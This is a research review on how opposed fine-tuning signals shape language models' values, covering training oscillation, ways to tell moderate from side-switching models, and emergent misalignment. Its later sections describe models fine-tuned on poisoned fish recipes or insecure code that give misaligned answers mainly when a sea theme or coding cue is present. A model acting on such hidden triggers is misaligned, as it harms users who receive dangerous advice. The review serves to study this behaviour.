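Rosenfeld and Risteski checked this account by showing the network a plain block of sky colour during training. The probability it gave to "plane" oscillated as they had predicted. The network's internal response to the colour grew rapidly, then slowly declined as the network came to rely on other features. They suggest that the oscillation causes this decline, because each swing raises the loss, and therefore the gradient, for the group that the feature harms. In a second network, VGG-11, which they trained with steps too small to cause oscillation, the response kept growing.

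This part may not carry over to values. A picture of a bird contains evidence that it isn't a plane, so the network can resolve the conflict by learning to use that evidence. If nothing in the egg question shows which answer a person would give, the model has no better feature to learn, and the two groups of examples will keep pushing its answer in opposite directions.

The pattern was less regular under more realistic training. With random batches of 128 images, the losses of paired groups still oscillated, but not at every step and not always in opposite directions. With Adam, the optimiser that most language-model training builds on, the weights of a small network moved smoothly along one side of the balance point instead of bouncing across it.

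Rosenfeld and Risteski also found pairs of opposing groups when they trained GPT-2 on web text. In one pair, a colon is followed by a new line in one group and by the word "the" in the other. In another pair, the full stop comes before the closing quotation mark in one group and after it in the other. This second pair is the closest to a value conflict, because writers follow two different conventions and the preceding words don't always show which one applies.

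They don't formally define an opposing signal or claim a complete explanation. Choosing the examples whose loss changes most guarantees that the changes will look large, but not that they will keep alternating.

### The edge of stability

In the one-parameter example, the swing becomes infinitely large when ηa reaches 2. Even with a single target, the parameter stops converging at this point, because each step multiplies its distance from the target by 1 − ηa. At a curvature of 2/η, it lands equally far away on the other side, and at any higher curvature it lands farther away each time.

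*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments from 2021 showing that when every training step uses the whole dataset, a network's largest curvature tends to rise to about this limit, 2/η, and then hover there. The loss goes up on some steps but continues to fall over longer periods. This state is called the edge of stability, and the rise in curvature that leads to it is called progressive sharpening. A real network can remain at the edge because its curvature, unlike the constant a, changes as the weights move.

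Rosenfeld and Risteski conjecture that opposing signals directly cause this behaviour. In their experiments, spikes in the overall loss coincided with large swings on the opposing groups. They also proved that in a simple two-layer linear network, strong opposing signals make the largest curvature fall at first and then rise. Oscillation followed in their simulations, but they did not prove that it does.

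The conjecture is unsettled. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes progressive sharpening as a property of the model that appears only if curvature starts below the level at which it would stabilise and the step size allows it to rise. On this account, conflict in the data isn't the main condition for sharpening. Mircea and colleagues rejected sharpening as an explanation for the opposed changes they measured in language models, because curvature along the update direction was falling when the conflict became severe. Gradient conflict can therefore occur without the rising curvature that produces large swings.

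### Later tests on language models

Larger language models do reach the edge of stability, though not under all conditions. Cai and colleagues examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 pretraining runs, with models of up to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they approximated the loss with a quadratic function, corrected for directions in which it curves downwards, and simulated further training with different step sizes. In one example, the simulation was stable at the actual step size but diverged at one 20% larger, so training was close to the edge. Many checkpoints gave similar results. Training was not close to the edge when the step size became small enough late in training, or when the batches were below a certain size.

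*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) reports on the curvature of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2, using a measure that needs less compute and is based on how far the weights can move along an update before the loss rises. Curvature by this measure fell early in pretraining, which is consistent with what Mircea and colleagues found, then rose through the rest of pretraining and midtraining. The model's developers were steadily reducing the step size η during that rise, which raises the limit of 2/η, so the rise doesn't show that the model was at the edge of stability.

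These studies didn't test fine-tuning on opposed values. Fine-tuning typically uses smaller steps than pretraining, and often smaller batches, so it may stay well below the edge. Any swing would then have to come from something other than curvature, such as the order of the data.

Kalra and colleagues also measured how large an update computed on one dataset can be before it raises the loss on another, which extends the idea of gradient conflict to steps of realistic size. When they computed updates for OLMo-2 mostly from mathematical text, the largest step that didn't raise the loss on general web text was about a tenth of the limit for other test data. Adding web text to the mixture raised this limit. At about 70% web text, the limits for the different tests were roughly equal, which allowed the largest step that harmed none of them. This fits the one-parameter example, in which mixed batches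 prevent training on one signal from undoing progress on the other, although mathematics and web text aren't opposed the way two values can be.

### Swings in behaviour between checkpoints

The closest evidence of a swing in behaviour comes from a study of grammar. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, which gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Every question in the training data fitted both rules. The models also learned to copy statements, some with a structure that favours the correct rule and others with a structure that favours the simpler rule. For each mixture of the two, Qin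 and colleagues trained 50 models from different random starting points and tested them every 2,000 steps.

All the models learned the training task, and their loss was stable. But on sentences that distinguish the two rules, the accuracy of some models swung widely between checkpoints. This happened more often when the copying data mixed the two structures. The models that settled ended at 0% or 100% accuracy on these sentences, so each had adopted one rule completely.

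The variety of the data also affected stability. In one set of runs, Qin and colleagues used copying data that all favoured the correct rule and varied the number of distinct sentence structures in it. With fewer than 5 structures, the models memorised patterns without learning a general rule. Between about 5 and 20, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the models reliably settled on the correct rule.

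Alternating targets don't explain this result well. In the one-parameter example, the data act directly on w, and moving away from the middle raises the average loss. Here, both rules fit the training questions, so a model can switch rules without visibly changing its loss. If values behave similarly, swings should be more likely on neutral prompts such as the rat question than on prompts in the training data, and a developer who watches only the training loss would miss them. But these were small models learning a narrow task, so the result may not apply to a pretrained assistant, which already has opinions about rats.

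Conflicting data can also weaken a model's preferences without any reported oscillation. In *When Inverse Data Outperforms* (2025), models fine-tuned on a mixture of forward and reverse reasoning problems barely favoured good answers over off-target ones, while models trained on either kind alone kept a clear preference for the good ones. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of data pulled training in competing directions, but they didn't test this.

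The closest work on values is *Value Drifts* (2025), which tracks during post-training whether models support, oppose or stay neutral on topics such as immigration. A similar experiment with two opposing training signals could test for oscillation directly, but it would need to measure the model's stances as well as its weights, because either can swing without the other.

Suppose w in the one-parameter example contributes to the log-odds of the cheaper-eggs answer. If nothing else favours either answer, a swing between −0.99 and +0.99 moves the probability of "cheaper" between 27% and 73%. If the rest of the network contributes 5 to the log-odds, the same swing keeps the probability above 98%, and a user would notice almost nothing. But if the assistant always gives its most probable answer, a swing of only 0.05 either side of even odds reverses its advice, even though the probability only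 moves between 49% and 51%.

The timing of checkpoints can also hide the swings. If the training data alternates between the two values in blocks of 50 steps, a full cycle takes 100 steps. A developer who saves a checkpoint every 500 steps would see the model at the same point in the cycle each time, so its stance would look steady.

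## How can a moderate model be told from one that switches sides?

Suppose a researcher tests an assistant trained on equal amounts of data favoring thrift (Signal A) and animal welfare (Signal B). The researcher scores each answer from −1, for a choice based purely on price, to +1, for one based purely on welfare, and finds an average of 0. A model that always recommends an even compromise would average 0, but so would a model that chooses purely on price half the time and purely on welfare the other half.

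### Four models with the same average

The table describes four idealised models. Each has an average score of 0 when tested on equal numbers of food and shopping prompts at an even number of checkpoints. The last three columns split the variance of the scores (their average squared distance from the mean) by source.

| Model | Scores | Within prompts | Between prompts | Between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
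| Moderate stance | Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer-to-answer switching | Half +1 and half −1 on every prompt | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Topic split | +1 on food, −1 on shopping | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Training oscillation | +1 at one checkpoint, −1 at the next | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To calculate the split, let s be the score of a single answer, m(x,t) the mean score for prompt x at checkpoint t, and m(t) the mean over all prompts at that checkpoint. Then

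Var(s) = E[Var(s | x,t)] + E[Varₓ m(x,t)] + Varₜ m(t),

where E is an average over whatever the variance inside the brackets leaves free. The three terms measure the spread among repeated answers to one prompt, among prompts at one checkpoint, and among checkpoints. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the same rule to split the variance of benchmark scores between questions and sampled answers.

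Real models will usually have more than one kind of variance. If a model decides by welfare in 90% of its answers about food and by price in 90% of its answers about shopping, its mean scores are +0.8 on food and −0.8 on shopping. The variance is 0.64 between prompts and 0.36 within them, so this is a topic split with some switching. A one-sided win, like a moderate stance, has almost no variance, but its average is close to −1 or +1.

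A model that moves steadily from price to welfare also varies between checkpoints, so variance alone doesn't prove oscillation. Adding up the absolute changes between successive checkpoints can distinguish the two. The sum equals the difference between the start and the end if the model moved steadily, and is much larger if it oscillated. *Signal and Noise* (2025) uses a measure of this kind, total variation, to track how much benchmark scores fluctuate during training. The "drift magnitude" in *Value Drifts* compares only the start and end of a training phase, so it would be zero for a model that swung to one side and came back.

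The split can also miss an oscillation if the model moves towards welfare on food while moving towards price on shopping, and then reverses both. The mean over all prompts stays at 0, so the formula counts the variance as differences between prompts. Plotting each topic separately over training avoids this mistake.

### Offsetting positions in existing models

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested 43 language models for this kind of hidden variation. They note that a voter can appear moderate by having no opinions, moderate opinions, or strong opinions that offset one another. They asked the models how they would vote on bills in the US Congress and on Supreme Court cases, and also asked them 46 policy questions from a national survey.

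The models looked moderate compared with members of Congress on the main partisan dimension, but many took strongly partisan positions on individual topics in the survey. Mistral Large, for example, was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion and strongly conservative on policing. But across all models and topics, roughly half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The results are good evidence that some models split by topic, but they don't show that equally strong liberal and conservative positions usually cancel out.

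Aldahoul and colleagues also scored each survey answer as +1 or −1 and calculated the variance of each model's 46 answers. The variance averaged 0.60 across models, compared with 0.79 for the median voter. They interpret it as a measure of inconsistency, but when every score is +1 or −1, the variance depends only on how many answers fall on each side, because it equals 1 minus the square of the mean. A variance of 0.60 means that about 82% of the answers were on one side. You can't tell from it which topics those answers were about or, because the researchers set the temperature to zero, whether a model would sometimes answer the same question differently.

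### How many answers a test needs

To detect switching, a researcher has to ask the same prompt repeatedly, at the sampling temperature the model will run at for users. If the true rate of welfare answers is 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±22 percentage points with 20 answers, ±10 with 100 and ±5 with 400.

Twenty answers are enough to tell a model that takes each side half the time from one that always gives the same answer, because the first would take the same side 20 times in a row only about once in 500,000 tests. Rare switching is harder to detect. If a model takes the minority side in 5% of its answers, a 20-answer test has a 36% chance of missing that side, compared with 0.6% for a 100-answer test.

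Small samples also make prompts look more different than they are. With 20 answers per prompt, a purely switching model's mean scores will vary between prompts by chance, with a variance of about 0.05. To correct for this, the researcher can divide the variance within prompts by the number of answers per prompt and subtract the result from the variance between prompts.

More answers per prompt don't make up for having too few prompts. Suppose a test draws 100 prompts at random from the two topics and collects 20 answers to each. The margin of error on the average score is about ±0.04 for a switching model and about ±0.20 for a model with a topic split. Repeating each prompt more times doesn't reduce the second margin, because the average depends on how many food prompts happened to be in the sample. Testing equal numbers of prompts from each topic solves this problem.

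Some errors don't shrink with a larger sample. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), averaging reduces the random variation from test items, prompt wordings and repeated runs, but not the effect of the chosen temperature or scoring method. If the scoring method counts compromises as support for welfare, a thousand more answers won't remove that error.

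### Training runs and controls

A single mixed model can't show whether the two signals compete, since training on less of each might produce the same result. The following runs distinguish between these explanations. Each run uses 8,000 examples, so the number of weight updates stays the same.

| Training examples | What the run shows |
|---|---|
| 8,000 thrift | The effect of Signal A alone |
| 8,000 welfare | The effect of Signal B alone |
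| 4,000 thrift, 4,000 welfare | The effect of an even mixture |
| 800, 2,000, 6,000 or 7,200 thrift, the rest welfare | How the result changes with the mixing fraction |
| 4,000 thrift, 4,000 neutral | The effect of halving Signal A without opposing it |
| 4,000 welfare, 4,000 neutral | The effect of halving Signal B without opposing it |
| 8,000 neutral | The effect of fine-tuning itself |

The neutral examples should resemble the ones they replace. The researcher could replace welfare examples with food questions of similar length that involve neither price nor animals, such as how long to boil rice.

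Suppose the thrift-only model recommends poison in 90% of its answers to the rat question and the evenly mixed model does so in 55%. If the model trained on thrift and neutral examples recommends it in 60%, most of the drop comes from dilution, and the opposing welfare examples account for only about 5 points. If that model instead recommends poison in 88%, the welfare examples account for nearly all of the drop.

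The run with only neutral examples is necessary because neutral data can change a model's apparent values. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, fine-tuned four small models on eight datasets, four political and four not, and gave each model a political questionnaire before and after. The share of answers that changed ranged from 27% for Falcon to 60% for Mistral. In Llama, training on a non-political question-answering dataset changed 48% of the answers, and training on a political one changed 46%. They found no consistent difference between the two kinds of data, so a change of stance after training on opposed values doesn't prove that those values caused it.

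The two single-signal models show how far each side can move the model. Their midpoint isn't necessarily 0, because the starting model may already lean one way. *Value Drifts* used another language model to generate a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then ran DPO twice, once with each side marked as better. The probability that Llama-3-3B supported immigration rose by 0.53 when training favoured support. When training favoured opposition, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition, because it had rarely opposed immigration to begin with. The experiment didn't test a mixture, but the asymmetry shows why a mixed model needs to be compared with both single-signal models.

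Training models at several mixing fractions helps distinguish moderation from a takeover by one signal. Average scores alone can't distinguish moderation from switching, because both could produce the same curve as the welfare share rises. At 75% welfare, for example, one model might score +0.5 on every answer, while another takes the welfare side (+1) in three-quarters of its answers and the price side (−1) in the rest. Both average +0.5, but the variance among answers to the same prompt is 0 for the moderate model and 0.75 for the switching one.

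The test prompts should cover shopping, food, both topics at once (the egg question) and neither (the rat question), with several paraphrases of each. If the model takes different sides on different paraphrases of the egg question but is consistent when the same wording is repeated, the wording determines the side rather than chance. Comparing matched prompts with and without a cue from the training data can then identify the trigger, and varying the price gap can test whether an apparent compromise depends on cost.

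Each run also needs to be repeated with several random seeds, which affect things such as the order of the training examples. In the grammar experiments by Qin and colleagues, models trained on the same data sometimes settled on opposite rules. If half the seeds produce a model that always decides by price and half produce one that always decides by welfare, the average over seeds is 0 even though every model is one-sided. The researcher should therefore calculate the variance for each seed before combining the seeds' results.

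The size of this effect depends on the task. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the scores of training runs that differed only in their seed varied by roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points on a 1,000-question benchmark. Kamal and colleagues found no significant difference between three seeds, but they tested only one dataset. Averaging the last few checkpoints of each run before comparing seeds, as *Signal and Noise* does, gives a less noisy estimate of the difference between seeds, but it would also average out any oscillation.

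### Asking for both sides

*VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tests whether a model keeps its stance when a prompt pushes it towards one side. A language model extracted about 115,000 pairs of prompts from Wikipedia sections on controversies. One prompt in a pair might ask the model to explain why it believes sweatshops harm workers, and the other why it believes they are a necessary part of economic development. Another language model rates how well the two answers agree, from −2 to +2. The model's consistency score is its average rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

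Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68, GPT-4o scored 25 and GPT-5 scored 26. A model that ignored the framing and picked sides at random would take the same side in half the pairs and score about 50. The low scores of GPT-4o and GPT-5 therefore suggest that they tend to argue for whichever side is named in the prompt. However, the models were explicitly asked for an argument, so a low score may partly reflect instruction-following rather than a lack of stable values.

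A high VAL-Bench score doesn't show that a model is moderate. A model that always took the same side would score 100. So would one that always decided by price on shopping and by welfare on food, because both prompts in a pair concern the same issue. VAL-Bench can detect switching caused by framing, but distinguishing the five outcomes would also require repeated answers and a score for which side each answer took.

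Refusals also complicate the scores. Gupta and colleagues count a pair as fully consistent if the model refuses both prompts and as half consistent if it refuses one. Claude Haiku 3.5 had the highest score, 69, but about 30 of those points came from refusals, since it refused both prompts in 15% of pairs and one prompt in another 30%. Refusals probably aren't the main reason for the gap between Claude and GPT-4o, though the researchers attribute much of the variation between models to them. If pairs with a refusal are excluded, Haiku's average is about 71, Sonnet 4's about 69 and GPT-4o's still about 25. In 15% of pairs, Sonnet 4 answered both prompts by saying it had too little information, which may also have raised its score.

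### Consistency measured from probabilities

An earlier study, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024), compared models' answers to related questions and to paraphrases, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question. It used more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics. Large models were fairly consistent, about as consistent as the 165 people in the study, but they were more consistent on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones. Llama 3, for example, was very consistent about women's rights and very inconsistent about euthanasia.

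Moore and colleagues found that pretrained models were generally more consistent than their fine-tuned versions, but in VAL-Bench the only purely pretrained model had the lowest score. Different measures could explain this. Moore and colleagues measured how much the probabilities a model gave to multiple-choice options varied between prompts, but not how much its answers to the same prompt would vary. A model that gave each side 50% on every question would therefore count as perfectly consistent, even though its sampled answers would keep switching.

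It also puts people at a disadvantage in the comparison with models. A person's answer counted as 100% for one option, so someone who was nearly undecided and answered two related questions differently was scored as completely reversing, while a model whose probability moved from 55% to 45% was scored as hardly changing.

### Political-compass tests

Researchers often describe the politics of language models using the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements to agree or disagree with on a four-point scale. A website converts the answers into an economic and a social score, each from −10 to +10, using a formula that isn't public. A model that scores near 0 may still have strong opinions that cancel out.

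Kamal and colleagues tested how stable the scores are by asking for answers with ten differently worded instructions. The wording strongly affected the economic scores and affected the social scores less uniformly. Decoding settings, which control how a model picks tokens, had little effect. Of the three settings tested, including temperature, only the number of candidate texts the model keeps in parallel made a significant difference, and only for one model. On a similar test called 8 Values, the wording again affected the scores, but none of the decoding settings did.

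Individual answers may have switched even though temperature had little effect on the final score, because switching mostly cancels out over 62 statements. If a model picked sides at random and every statement counted equally, its average on a scale from −1 to +1 would typically vary by only about 0.13 between tests. Comparing the answers to each statement across tests would reveal switching that could easily be missed in the final scores.

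Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured the effects of sampling and wording separately in a different test, using ten questions from international surveys of values. They asked 12 models each question with 10 random seeds and 30 versions of the instructions. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation over seeds to the standard deviation over wordings, then divided the sum by the standard deviation between models. In 49 of 117 cases (42%), the ratio was above 1, meaning that this noise exceeded the typical difference between models.

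A friendly or combative tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units on a map of cultural values, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1. The ratio can also be high because the models all give similar answers, so it doesn't directly measure how unstable a model is. In an experiment on two value signals, it would be better to compare the effect of rewording with the difference between the two models trained on one signal each. If rewording the egg question changes the mixed model's score by a large fraction of that difference, its score on a single wording is weak evidence of its stance.

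### When refusals and hedges look like moderation

If the scoring scheme gives 0 to any answer that doesn't take a side, a model that refuses every question looks perfectly moderate. "Pay for free-range if it costs less than a pound more" is a compromise that a shopper can act on, unlike a refusal or "There are arguments on both sides." A researcher should record compromises, noncommittal answers and refusals separately, calculate the variance only for answers that take a position, and report how many of those there are. Similarly, when a model gave fewer than two usable answers to a question, Nguyen and Ahmad recorded its variance as undefined, not zero. Llama3.1-8B, for instance, refused every version of the questions on homosexuality and abortion.

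Training data can teach this kind of neutrality. In *Value Drifts*, fine-tuning Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of conversations with an older OpenAI model, raised the neutral share of its answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. The researchers classified 72% of the relevant WildChat examples as neutral and suggest this is because the older model tended to give refusal-like answers. An increase in neutral answers after training on opposed values could have a similar cause, particularly if the examples include refusals.

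Some answers lean to one side without openly taking it. *AI in the Gray* (2023) gives an example in which ChatGPT listed arguments for and against a proposition but used tentative language in the arguments against. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes outright refusals from answers that omit or play down important facts. An answer about eggs that discusses prices but never mentions the hens favours thrift, though it may sound neutral.

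Researchers can also ask the model to argue for each side. *POW* (2025) measured both a model's default political position and the range of positions it would argue for. DeepSeek-R1 would argue only for positions covering about 1% of the political map, near the centre on economics and somewhat authoritarian. Such a narrow range could reflect a firm stance or a refusal to discuss other views, so researchers still have to read the answers.

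Forced choices create the opposite problem. A moderate model that can answer only "support" or "oppose" can't express its compromise and may pick a side more or less arbitrarily. Aldahoul and colleagues found an extreme case in the pretrained version of Mistral Nemo, which answered "support" to every question when that option came first and "oppose" when the order was reversed. Its average score over the two orders would be 0, but that score wouldn't measure its values.

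The judge that classifies longer answers also makes mistakes. Suppose a model always takes the welfare side and the judge assigns a random 10% of its answers to the price side. The average falls from 1 to 0.8 and the variance within prompts rises from 0 to 0.36, so the model appears to switch. A judge that labels mild recommendations as neutral makes a switching model look more moderate.

In *Value Drifts*, the judge agreed with two of the researchers on 92% of 100 sampled answers, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The judge gave each answer a probability of support, neutrality and opposition, and the researchers averaged these over five answers to the same question. An average of half support and half opposition could come from answers that switch sides or from answers that the judge rated about equally likely to be either. Keeping the five results separate would help distinguish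 the two cases.

Gupta and colleagues checked the VAL-Bench judge against pairs of answers they had generated to be fully consistent or fully inconsistent. It gave the consistent pairs an average of 81.5, where 100 was correct, and the inconsistent pairs 8.1, where 0 was correct. People who rated a sample of the same pairs averaged 99 and 3. A researcher studying mixed values could build a similar set from answers already known to be compromises, one-sided recommendations, lists of arguments or refusals. The judge's error rate on each type would show whether it tends to mistake switching for moderation or the reverse.

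## Why can one signal hold its own topic while the other wins everywhere else?

A model can fit two opposed signals at once if they cover different topics and the prompt shows which one applies. The clearest example is Dubiński and colleagues' recipe dataset, in which every fish dish contains poison and every other dish is safe. Models trained on it gave harmful answers to some sea-themed questions and mostly behaved normally on other topics. A short loss calculation shows why training favours this result.

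### The cost of ignoring the topic

Suppose 20% of the recipes are poisoned fish dishes and 80% are safe dishes without fish. A model that ignores the dish does best by poisoning 20% of all recipes. Its average loss on the choice between poisoned and safe is then −0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.8 ln 0.8, or 0.50 nats per recipe. A model that poisons all fish dishes and nothing else has zero loss on this choice, so training favours checking for fish.

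Without the safe recipes, a model that poisons every dish and a model that poisons only fish dishes would both have a loss of zero, because they behave the same on every dish left in the data. Nothing in the data would then favour the narrower behaviour. The safe recipes push the model to check the topic, even though none of them mentions fish.

Checking the topic lowers the loss most when the two signals are equally common. The reduction is 0.33 nats per example when 10% of the recipes are poisoned, 0.61 at 30% and 0.69 at 50%. It is smaller if the topic doesn't reliably predict which signal an example follows. Suppose thrift and animal welfare are mixed evenly, and 10% of the examples on each topic take the other topic's side. Checking the topic then lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.33, and the best model still takes the other topic's side in 10% of its answers on each topic.

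### A model with three weights

The optimum doesn't show what happens on prompts outside the training data. To work that out, suppose the log-odds of a poisoned answer are the sum of the weights that apply to the prompt. A general weight applies to every prompt, a fish weight only to fish dishes, and a third weight only to other dishes. The general weight starts at −5 and the others at zero, so the model initially poisons 0.7% of its answers. SFT then adjusts all three weights by gradient descent until 99% of the fish recipes contain poison.

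| Training data | Poison in fish recipes | Poison in other recipes | Harmful answers outside both topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned fish recipes only | 99% | 45% | 45% |
| 20% poisoned fish, 80% safe others | 99% | 0.3% | 11% |

When the model trains only on fish recipes, each update raises the general weight and the fish weight by the same amount, because both contribute to every training example. Half of the change therefore affects everything else the model does. In the mixture, the safe recipes push the general weight back down, so the fish weight has to supply more of the change. Some harm still spreads outside both topics, because the weight for other dishes makes part of the correction and the general weight stays partly raised.

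These percentages hold only if all three weights have equal influence. If each unit of the general weight counted double, the 45% in the first row would become 94%.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found something in real models similar to the general weight. They fine-tuned models on a single theme, then compared their activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads text, with those of the original models. The average difference over the first few tokens revealed the theme, even on unrelated web text. When the researchers amplified this difference while a model answered ordinary requests, the model wrote text that resembled the fine-tuning data.

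They then cancelled the shift, which raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tested and lowered the loss on ordinary web text in two. The shift therefore helped the models fit their narrow data but made two of them worse at predicting ordinary text. When the researchers added 4,000 unrelated web texts to 40,000 fine-tuning documents, the traces became much weaker, and with 80,000 web texts, amplifying the remaining difference had little effect. In one model, Llama 3.2 1B, the extra text also made the model learn the documents' intended content less well. The mixing experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't test a conflict between values, because the documents were about false facts and the added text was unrelated to them rather than opposed.

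### Poisoned fish recipes

Dubiński and colleagues collected the names of 3,000 fish and seafood dishes and 3,000 other dishes. They generated a poisoned recipe for each fish or seafood dish and a safe recipe for each of the others. One recipe for baked cod calls for crushed oleander leaves, which are toxic. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisoned.

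They tested the models on eight questions unrelated to recipes. Each question had an ordinary version and a sea-themed version, and they sampled 100 answers to each. The table shows how often GPT-4o, trained with 20% poisoned recipes, gave misaligned answers to the three questions they highlight.

| Question | Sea-themed version | Ordinary | Sea-themed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make money quickly | In the maritime industry | 0% | 4.3% |
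| What to do when bored | On a fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| Which historical figures to invite to dinner | To a seafood dinner | 0% | 1.4% |

The 1.4% is only one or two answers in a hundred, so the result for that question is weak on its own. But the sea-themed questions got more misaligned answers on average at all three mixing fractions and in both models, and the rate rose with the share of poisoned recipes. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, this GPT-4o model was as accurate as the original. Models with ordinary emergent misalignment are much less accurate, at 47.4%.

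The split was less clean in GPT-4.1. The paper's main text reports no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions at any mixing fraction, but its appendix shows GPT-4.1 giving some even with 10% poisoned recipes, and more clearly at 30%. This result is closer to the second row of the three-weight table, where mixing greatly reduces the spread of harm but doesn't stop it.

The results also show that the harmful signal affects answers outside its training topic. The prompt about a bored person on a fishing trip was not a recipe request, and the misaligned answers were not about poisoned food.

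### Insecure code mixed with ordinary chat

In the recipe data, the two signals have the same form and differ only in the dish. Dubiński and colleagues also mixed two completely different kinds of data. The harmful part was the insecure code from the original work on emergent misalignment. The benign part was requests for help from an existing chat dataset, with answers by GPT-4.1. They varied the share of code from 0% to 100% and usually trained three models per mixture, each with a different random seed.

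They then asked the ordinary versions of the eight questions with and without a coding cue. The cue was a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a piece of Python text.

| Share of insecure code | Coding cue | Misaligned answers, GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mixture up to 90% | No | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
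| 20% | Yes | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Yes | 25.0% | 43.3% |

For GPT-4o, more than quadrupling the share of insecure code raised the rate of misaligned answers with the cue by less than three percentage points. The loss calculation suggests this is because the best answer on each topic no longer depends on the mixing fraction once a model checks the topic. The fraction then only determines how much practice the model gets, so a small share can be enough. Dubiński and colleagues still found misaligned answers with the cue when only 5% of the data was insecure code. GPT-4.1's rate continued to rise, so 20% may not have been enough practice for that model.

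Other coding cues worked too. Putting the question inside the code of a web application or a fill-in-the-blank code template had the largest effect on GPT-4o, while a note that the user was a professional Python programmer had a smaller effect. The pattern also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, with both insecure code and bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain the answer to a complete beginner.

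The averages hide differences between questions. In one question, the user offers to fulfil a single wish for the model, whatever the cost, and asks what it wants. With the coding cue, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to this question peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code, then fell as the share increased. On other questions, misalignment appeared abruptly above some threshold. To check whether such patterns were noise, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models instead of three at 20%, 50% and 90% insecure code, and the confidence intervals of the peak and the trough didn't overlap. They don't explain the peaks. The three-weight model doesn't explain them either, because in it more code can only strengthen the harmful side on coding prompts. An experiment on two values that tested only a 50% mixture could therefore find an unusually strong or weak effect on a particular question.

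The percentages also depend on the automated judge. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that measured rates of emergent misalignment shift substantially when researchers re-score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. These scoring choices are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 25.0% and less than 0.4%, but they could easily change the difference between 22.3% and 25.0%.

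### How a tenth of the data won everywhere else

In the mixture with 90% insecure code, benign chat was only a tenth of the data, yet it determined almost all of the answers to prompts without a coding cue. Dilution explains this poorly, because replacing a tenth of the code with unrelated text would remove only a tenth of the harmful examples. In the original experiments, GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions about 20% of the time, compared with less than 0.4% for the mixture.

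The test questions help explain the result. "Hey I feel bored" looks much more like the chat data than a programming task, so it arguably falls within the benign signal's own topic. The experiment therefore shows that each signal controls responses to prompts that resemble its own examples, but not which signal would control the response to a prompt that resembles neither. The ordinary questions in the recipe experiment are closer to neutral, since they aren't about fish dishes or other dishes, but benign recipes made up 70% to 90% of the data in that experiment.

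The models' behavior before this fine-tuning probably matters as well. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had already been through safety training and answered all the ordinary questions harmlessly. The benign examples only had to preserve that behavior, and because GPT-4.1 wrote the answers in them, they were close to what the models would have produced anyway. In the three-weight model, this corresponds to the general weight starting at −5 rather than at zero, and the harmful signal has to overcome that starting point on every topic.

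Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, provide some evidence that the original model influences where harmful training takes effect. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 on several narrow datasets and scored the answers to hundreds of other questions. The original model's activations on a question, recorded before fine-tuning, predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in the later scores. The harmlessness of a fine-tuned model's answers also had a correlation of about 0.3 with the harmlessness of the pretrained model's answers to the same questions. But the same model gave different results after training on different datasets, so the original model can't be the whole explanation. The datasets also contained no opposing signal.

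Another result from Dubiński and colleagues fits this account. They trained models to answer trivia questions wrongly and varied how likely the training answers were under the model being trained. When the answers were less likely, a cue could later bring out more misalignment.

A direct test would be to train two starting models with opposite habits on the same mixture. If both ended up benign on prompts without a cue, the benign data would be the cause, whereas if each kept its original habits, the cause would be the starting model.

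### Benign training after harmful training

Dubiński and colleagues came closest to such a test. They trained GPT-4o first on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of benign chat. With 10,000 examples, misaligned answers to the ordinary questions almost disappeared. The benign data therefore overrode the recently learned misalignment on these questions, though the model's earlier safety training may have made recovery easier.

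With the coding cue, 0.41% of the answers were still misaligned, around ten times the rate without it, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The test used eight questions, with 100 answers to each in each of three training runs, so 0.41% is only about ten answers out of 2,400. In one of the models, the misaligned answers came from only two of the questions. The rate is far below the 22% to 25% that GPT-4o reached when the code and chat were mixed, so later benign training removed most of the cued behaviour as well.

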